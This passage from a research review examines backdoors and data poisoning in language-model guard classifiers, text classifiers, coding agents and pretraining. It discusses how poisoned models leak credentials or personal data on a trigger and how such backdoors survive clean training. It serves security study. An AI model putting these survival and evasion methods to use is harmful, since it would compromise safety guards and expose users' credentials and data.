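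The updates can also introduce a new backdoor. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rapid Poison* that when developers repeatedly fine-tune guard classifiers on newly discovered attacks, poisoned examples can enter the fine-tuning data.

### Language models as guards

A guard classifier checks what users send to a chatbot or what the chatbot answers. Many guards are fine-tuned language models, so a guard built on somebody else's weights could inherit a backdoor, just as a sentiment classifier could.

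Newer guard models may need no fine-tuning by the user. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 with open weights, takes the operator's written policy as input along with each text and classifies the text against it, so the operator can change the policy without changing the weights. If someone published a poisoned copy of such a model, operators could use it without the clean fine-tuning that might weaken the backdoor, and the relevant success rate would be the one measured at release. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than the new models, so operators have reason to keep training their own.

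In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data of a 1-billion-parameter Llama guard model to see how easily it would learn a backdoor. The share of prompts containing the trigger that the model classified as safe rose from 45.0% to 82.9%, while its accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 92.7%.

The 45% baseline is surprisingly high for such an accurate guard, possibly because Tong and colleagues define success as the share of all triggered inputs that get the attacker's preferred answer. If nearly half the test prompts were safe, a good guard would label those safe with or without a trigger. The backdoor would then account for the other 38 points, about two-thirds of the possible increase.

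Tong and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning on a different model from the poisoned guard. This was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral that grades other models' answers from 1 to 5 and had been backdoored to give the top grade to answers containing "cf". Clean fine-tuning reduced the number of triggered answers that received the top grade from 75 to 5 out of 80, but it also lowered the grader's agreement with a stronger model from 45% to 35%. Averaging the grader's weights with those of another model removed the effect entirely and raised agreement to 54%.

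A more recent study, *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), considers an insider who can edit a guard's training data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B with LoRA to guard against biological misuse. About 32 poisoned examples gave the backdoor a success rate near 100%, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000, where they made up about one example in a thousand. On an internal Anthropic guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 harmful texts with 32 poisoned examples and on all 100 with 128.

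Adding clean data to the same training run therefore did little to weaken the backdoor. Bowers and colleagues did not test whether it would survive a later round of clean training.

Bowers and colleagues' guards also became easier to fool with some other messages that resembled the trigger, and testers might notice this false triggering. Adding correctly labelled near-copies of the trigger often prevented it, much as partial triggers did in SOS, but the backdoor then needed 256 poisoned examples instead of 32. Bowers and colleagues set the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of about 5,000 harmless queries. This is closer to how an operator would choose a threshold than the fixed 50% used in the older tests.

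A search of research papers and the general web found no documented case of a poisoned spam, moderation or guard classifier in actual use. The search did not include incident databases, and it would have missed undiscovered cases. An operator who sees a few strange messages get past a filter will probably attribute them to ordinary errors, since every filter makes some.

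## Tasks with more than two possible answers, and agents

Nearly all the classifiers discussed so far choose between two labels, which makes the attacker's job easier than it would be in most other tasks. If a spam filter misclassifies a spam email, it labels the email "not spam", which is what the attacker wants. The trigger therefore only has to push the model away from the right answer, without steering it towards a particular wrong one.

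With more than two labels, a misclassified input may not get the label the attacker wants. If a trigger only made the classifier pick a label at random, the flip rate would be 50% with two labels but 11% with nine. A high flip rate on a nine-class task is therefore better evidence that the backdoor controls the output.

A classifier's output is also a single decision, and the attacker needs no particular wording or action. To leak a password, however, a coding agent has to write a working command that names the right file and destination, in a form that the surrounding software will execute.

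### Four to nine classes

Planting a backdoor in a five-class classifier is not hard. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) poisoned the training data of a BERT model for SST-5, a dataset of film reviews with five grades. Replacing the last word of a neutral sentence with "first" made the model classify it as strongly positive with 99.99% confidence. Several kinds of trigger had success rates close to 100%. The model's accuracy on clean text was only about 55%, but the poisoning contributed little to this, since five-way grading is difficult for an unpoisoned model too.

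When a model misgrades nearly half of all clean reviews, some triggered reviews will reach the target class by ordinary error, especially those from the neighbouring grade. The clean-model control therefore matters at least as much here as with two labels. Chen and colleagues didn't fine-tune the backdoored classifiers on clean data before testing them, so their results don't show whether such a backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

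*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* tests whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning when the attacker doesn't choose a target label. BERT summarises a text in 768 numbers attached to a special token at the start, and the victim's classification layer takes only those numbers as input. The attacker trains the model to produce the same fixed set of numbers for any text that contains the trigger. For ordinary text, the attacker trains it to stay close to the output of a frozen copy of the clean model. The attacker needs no labelled data and doesn't have to know the victim's task.

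After the victim fine-tunes the model, it should give every text with the trigger the same label, but the fine-tuning determines which one. The attacker can only find out by querying the finished classifier. Zhang and colleagues' attack works the same way.

With two labels, an attacker can cover both by planting one trigger that produces a fixed output V and another that produces −V. The classification layer, with weights W and a constant b, turns these into the scores W·V + b and −W·V + b. If b is small, the two sets of scores are nearly opposite, so each trigger should lead to a different label. Two opposite outputs can't cover nine labels, so the researchers planted eight or nine triggers at once and counted how many labels the triggers reached, averaging over ten repetitions.

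They tried two sets of output patterns. In the "corner" set, each third of the 768 numbers is either all 1 or all −1, which gives eight combinations. The "graded" set starts with all numbers at −1 and changes one eighth of them to 1 at a time, which gives nine. The table shows the percentage of classes reached, next to the percentage expected if each trigger simply landed on a random class:

| Dataset | Classes | Corner set | Chance, 8 triggers | Graded set | Chance, 9 triggers |
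|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 95 | 90 | 75 | 92 |
| Subjects | 4 | 90 | 90 | 77.5 | 92 |
| YouTube | 9 | 67.8 | 61 | 45.6 | 65 |

Chance coverage is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^m for k classes and m triggers. The corner set does about as well as chance and the graded set does worse. Doubling the triggers on the nine-class task raised coverage to 82% for the corner set and 58% for the graded set, where chance would give 85% and 87%. The researchers take the corner set's higher coverage as support for their idea that classes are spread evenly through the space of possible outputs. But these figures would be much the same if the attacker had no control over which class each trigger produced.

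Coverage is lower with nine classes than with four mainly because it is harder to make a trigger lead to a chosen class, not necessarily because the backdoor is weaker. An attacker who wants one particular class out of nine has about a one in three chance that none of the eight triggers leads to it.

The same attack works on named-entity recognition, in which the model labels every word as part of a name or as an ordinary word. With a trigger in the text, accuracy on names fell from 98.5% to zero, mostly because the model labelled them as ordinary words. Accuracy across all words fell only from 99.7% to 73.1%, because most words aren't names. The experiment shows that the attack can hide names, but not that it can make the model label a person's name as a company's.

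### How many triggers it takes to flip a text

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* proposes "effectiveness" to measure how reliably a trigger works once it maps to a class, which coverage doesn't measure. Effectiveness is the smallest number of insertions that moves a text into the trigger's class, so a lower number is better for the attacker. The researchers argue that a success rate for a fixed number of triggers is not very informative, because one trigger may have no effect in a long text, while many triggers may flip every short one.

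They compared their attack with RIPPLES, planted in every case with SST-2 film reviews. The victims fine-tuned on samples of 8,000 texts. These are the average numbers of triggers needed, with the datasets running from short texts to long ones:

| Victim's data | Task | RIPPLES | Fixed-output attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twitter | Toxicity | 6.27 | 1.14 |
| OffensEval | Toxicity | 1.95 | 1.00 |
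| Amazon | Sentiment | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| IMDb | Sentiment | 4.03 | 1.53 |
| Enron | Spam | 9.30 | 5.02 |
| Ling-Spam | Spam | 8.85 | 6.17 |

In the toxicity and spam rows, the victim's task differs from the attacker's, a case the 2020 domain-shift tests did not cover. A RIPPLES backdoor that needed one trigger in a film review needed six in a tweet of similar length. The change of task can't fully explain this increase, since two triggers were enough for OffensEval, which is also a toxicity task.

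The comparison includes no unpoisoned model, so it doesn't show how many nonsense words it would take to flip a text's label without a backdoor. This matters most for the tweets, because six extra words are a good part of a tweet. It probably matters less for Enron, because thirty nonsense words flipped almost none of the labels given by the clean spam filter of 2020.

Effectiveness can also depend on where the triggers are placed. In the model that Zhang and colleagues published, one symbol needed an average of 4.38 insertions at random positions, but placing it at the beginning of the text succeeded 98.7% of the time. Position made no difference in the test by Kurita and colleagues, but it evidently can when the backdoor is weaker.

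The researchers also varied the amount of clean training. Most triggers kept working until the victim trained on about 128,000 Amazon reviews, and the attack failed at 512,000. Repeating the training data weakened the attack much less. Over 25 passes, the number of triggers needed rose at first and then levelled off.

Common words survived surprisingly well as triggers. "The" appeared 40,124 times in the victim's 8,000 reviews and still needed only 1.72 insertions, whereas "great" needed 8.4 and "bad" 14.8. In this attack, a trigger's relevance to the victim's task seems to have done more to erase it than its frequency did. Unlike RIPPLES, the fixed-output attack doesn't rely on the trigger's embedding, and restoring the clean model's embeddings didn't change the triggered output.

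### A backdoor in a coding agent

Zhan and colleagues measured backdoor survival on a much harder task, in which agents fix faults in software projects by reading files, running commands and editing code over many turns. The trigger was a short comment in a piece of code, and the target behaviour was a command that sends stored credentials to the attacker. They planted the backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights (3B, 7B and 30B). To do this, they used pairs of contexts that were identical except for the trigger, matching the malicious response to the context with the trigger and the normal response to the one without it.

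The victim's training began with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of agents solving problems. It continued with 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent earned full reward for solving a task and partial reward for an unsolved one if its code change resembled the correct one.

To measure ASR, the researchers took 100 partly completed tasks containing the trigger and generated one response to each. Only a correctly formed command with the right file and destination counted, so a model that merely wrote about the command scored nothing. They also tested the same 100 contexts without the trigger. The basic backdoor's ASR was 100% at release in all three models. These are the percentages afterwards:

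| Model | Basic, after fine-tuning | Basic, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7B | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30B | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the basic backdoor, and reinforcement learning changed little. None of the basic models issued the command in the 100 clean contexts. An unpoisoned model should almost never issue the exact target command, so a rate of even 7% is clear evidence that the backdoor survived. In a sentiment test, the same rate would be indistinguishable from ordinary errors.

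The change from 7% to 8% in the 30B model is one extra success in 100. Treated as independent samples, the two rates differ by 1 point with a standard error of

√(0.07 × 0.93/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) = 0.037

The 95% interval for the change therefore runs from a drop of about 6 points to a rise of about 8. Comparing the answers context by context wouldn't make the result significant, because a net change of one context never is. The experiment supports "no large change", but it can't show whether reinforcement learning slightly strengthened or weakened the backdoor.

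Zhan and colleagues also report larger increases in a second test, which puts the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task. The rate for the basic 30B backdoor rose from 6% to 12%, but this could still be chance. An earlier version of the experiment provides stronger evidence, with the 7B rate rising from 51% to 70%. The researchers don't know what caused the increases or whether they would recur.

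#### Why reinforcement learning may have changed so little

The reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the finished code, and the trigger never appears in the training tasks, so nothing in this stage penalises the backdoor. The highest learning rate was also only 5e-7, a hundredth of the rate used for fine-tuning, and training ran for a twentieth as many steps. By this crude measure, reinforcement learning could move the weights only about one two-thousandth as far as fine-tuning. A longer run at a higher rate might have removed more of the backdoor.

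How much further fine-tuning weakened the backdoor depended on the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the 7B model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. When Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with a 17% ASR on 4,871 new records, its ASR fell to 2%. Similarly, in the Amazon experiment, fine-tuning on new reviews erased triggers that had survived repeated training on the same reviews. However, the new records came from failed attempts at tasks, so novelty may not be the only reason the ASR fell.

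In the earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and victim's data partly overlapped, and the basic backdoor kept 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model after fine-tuning. When the two datasets shared no tasks, the backdoor kept 20% and 8%. The overlap may have helped the attacker, as full knowledge of the data does in the classifier tests, though the 3B difference is large given that very few complete records overlapped.

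#### The strengthened attack

The strengthened attack adds training before release to increase the backdoor's initial strength and gradient compatibility. The attacker estimates the victim's updates from separate clean records.

Without the part of the training that aligns the backdoor with clean updates, the 7B model issued the malicious command in 99% of clean contexts, and the victim's fine-tuning then eliminated the behaviour completely. One plausible reason is that every clean example helps correct a model that misbehaves all the time, whereas clean training has almost nothing to correct in a selective backdoor. Selectivity may therefore help a backdoor survive fine-tuning as well as avoid detection.

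### What accuracy on a simple task would miss

Before poisoning, the 30B model solved 101 of the 300 real software problems in SWE-bench Lite (33.7%). The poisoned model solved 20 (6.7%) when released. It never issued the malicious command in the 100 clean contexts, so a test of single responses that looked only for that command would have found nothing wrong.

A small loss of reliability at each step can cause a large loss over a long task. Suppose an agent must get all 50 steps of a problem right. An agent that is right 97.8% of the time at each step solves about a third of such problems, and one that is right 94.7% of the time solves about 7%. This is only an illustration, because real agents can recover from mistakes. On a task with one decision, the same damage would lower accuracy by only about three points, little more than the two that Kurita and colleagues allowed.

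A developer who ran SWE-bench Lite would probably reject the 30B model, so its 7% or 8% is weak evidence about a backdoor in a model that people would use. Clean training didn't repair the model, which solved only 4.7% of SWE-bench Lite after both stages.

The trigger may not have caused the 30B model's drop in performance. Zhan and colleagues don't report a 30B model trained on the same records without the backdoor, and the clean fine-tuning that followed lowered performance slightly further. The training records or settings may have been a poor fit for this model. The smaller models improved after poisoning. The original 7B model solved none of the problems and the poisoned one solved 4.3%, so a developer comparing the two would have preferred the poisoned model. After the victim's training, the poisoned model solved 9.0%.

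### Other agents trained with reinforcement learning

A year earlier, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (*Malice in Agentland*, 2025) had found much greater persistence. They trained Qwen models to handle customer-service requests with software tools, and planted a backdoor that sends the customer's personal data to the attacker. All the training records came from a retail setting, and half were poisoned. The victim then fine-tuned the models on up to 5,000 clean examples, made up of 70 airline records and general examples of tool use. ASR stayed above 90%. In a separate test with web-browsing agents, it stayed at 100% even after the victim trained on a clean version of the poisoned dataset.

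Part of the gap between these results and the 7% to 20% in coding agents may come from how the researchers counted successes. Boisvert and colleagues counted a task as a success for the attacker if the agent leaked data at any point, whereas Zhan and colleagues generated one response per context. A backdoor that fires 20% of the time would fire at least once in 89% of tasks that each offered ten independent chances. The published results don't show how many chances each task offered. The models, triggers and clean data also differed.

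Boisvert and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a different model, which was trained on data that was 5% poisoned and had no clean fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Three passes through 200 clean retail tasks raised the share of tasks solved from 35.4% to 45.3%, while ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The agent can leak the data and still complete the customer's request, so rewarding completion doesn't discourage the leak.

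A two-label test can't show how the attacker's choice of action affects how soon users notice a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor that sends a browsing agent to the attacker's website. The attack worked in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A user would notice that failure much sooner than a silent leak.

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, had already examined reinforcement learning with a different kind of reward. According to Zhan and colleagues, its models had a backdoor that made them write code with security flaws. The training rewarded answers that another model rated as helpful, honest and harmless. Unlike the reward for solving a task, this one was meant to make the models safer, but it also failed to remove the backdoor. In one configuration, the models inserted slightly more flaws after training than before,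 which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or a result of improved coding ability.

### Poison in the pretraining data

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without publishing a model, by putting documents on the web that a developer later uses for pretraining. The attacker then controls a small part of the data and none of the weights.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

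This test measures how easily a model learns a backdoor, and the target is easy to hit because any gibberish counts, much as any error counts in a two-label test. To examine survival, Souly and colleagues trained a different model, Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, and the speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

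Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the experiment to a finished agent that writes terminal commands. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The victim's clean training was supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The target was a command that runs a program the attacker supplies.

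They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare symbols hidden in text attached to the request. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which employees of that company would type without the attacker doing anything. These are the percentages after all the clean training, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Rare string, one response | Rare string, at least one of 32 | File path, one response | File path, at least one of 32 |
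|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| 1.7B | 0.4 | 4.0 | 10.9 | 51.9 |
| 4B | 1.8 | 10.5 | 50.9 | 92.7 |

The backdoor survived, most strongly in the largest model. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but that prediction rests on only three sizes, up to 4 billion weights. Zhan and colleagues found no steady increase with size, and individual runs varied widely. For the 1.7B model with the file-path trigger, the three runs gave 24%, about 48% and 84% on the 32-response measure.

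The form of the poison made a large difference. These results come from documents that describe the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if explaining how a system works. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent gave only 3.2% in the 4B model with the file-path trigger, and zero with the rare string. The researchers suggest that clean training easily overwrites a response pattern but doesn't correct a false belief, though they did not test this directly.

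Clean fine-tuning seemed to reveal this backdoor. In the 4B model, the rare string's 32-response rate was 0.4% after pretraining and 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning, because the model had to learn the agent's format before it could issue commands. A persistence ratio would be meaningless here, since the starting rate was low mostly because the model hadn't yet learned that format. Reinforcement learning then changed the rates little, although its learning rate was 40 times the highest that Zhan and colleagues used. But the run was short, with only 200 training tasks.

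These poisoned models were as capable as clean ones. The 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Backdooring an agent therefore does not always cause the heavy loss of ability seen in the 30B coding model. Unpoisoned models never issued the command.

### Low success rates and repeated attempts

A spammer whose trigger works 2% of the time gains very little, but one success may be enough for an attacker who wants credentials. In the test that places the trigger as early as possible, the basic backdoor in the 7B coding agent still worked in 2 of 100 contexts after all the clean training. If an attacker gets 50 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success is

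1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 1 − 0.364 = 63.6%

The 2% estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two successes in 100. A 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%, so the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts could be anywhere from about 24% to 97%.

The other difficulty is that the formula assumes independent tries. Zhan and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so repeating the same context would give the same response every time. Agents that choose tokens with some randomness can respond differently on each try, but in Hu and colleagues' results, repetition still helped less than the formula predicts. With the rare string, the 4B model issued the command in 1.8% of single responses. If tries were independent, at least one of 32 would succeed for roughly 40% of requests, but the measured figure was 10.5% because the successes were concentrated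 in certain requests.

An attacker who retries one request may therefore fail every time. Attempts are closer to independent, as the 63.6% figure requires, when the attacker places the trigger in files that many agents read during different tasks.
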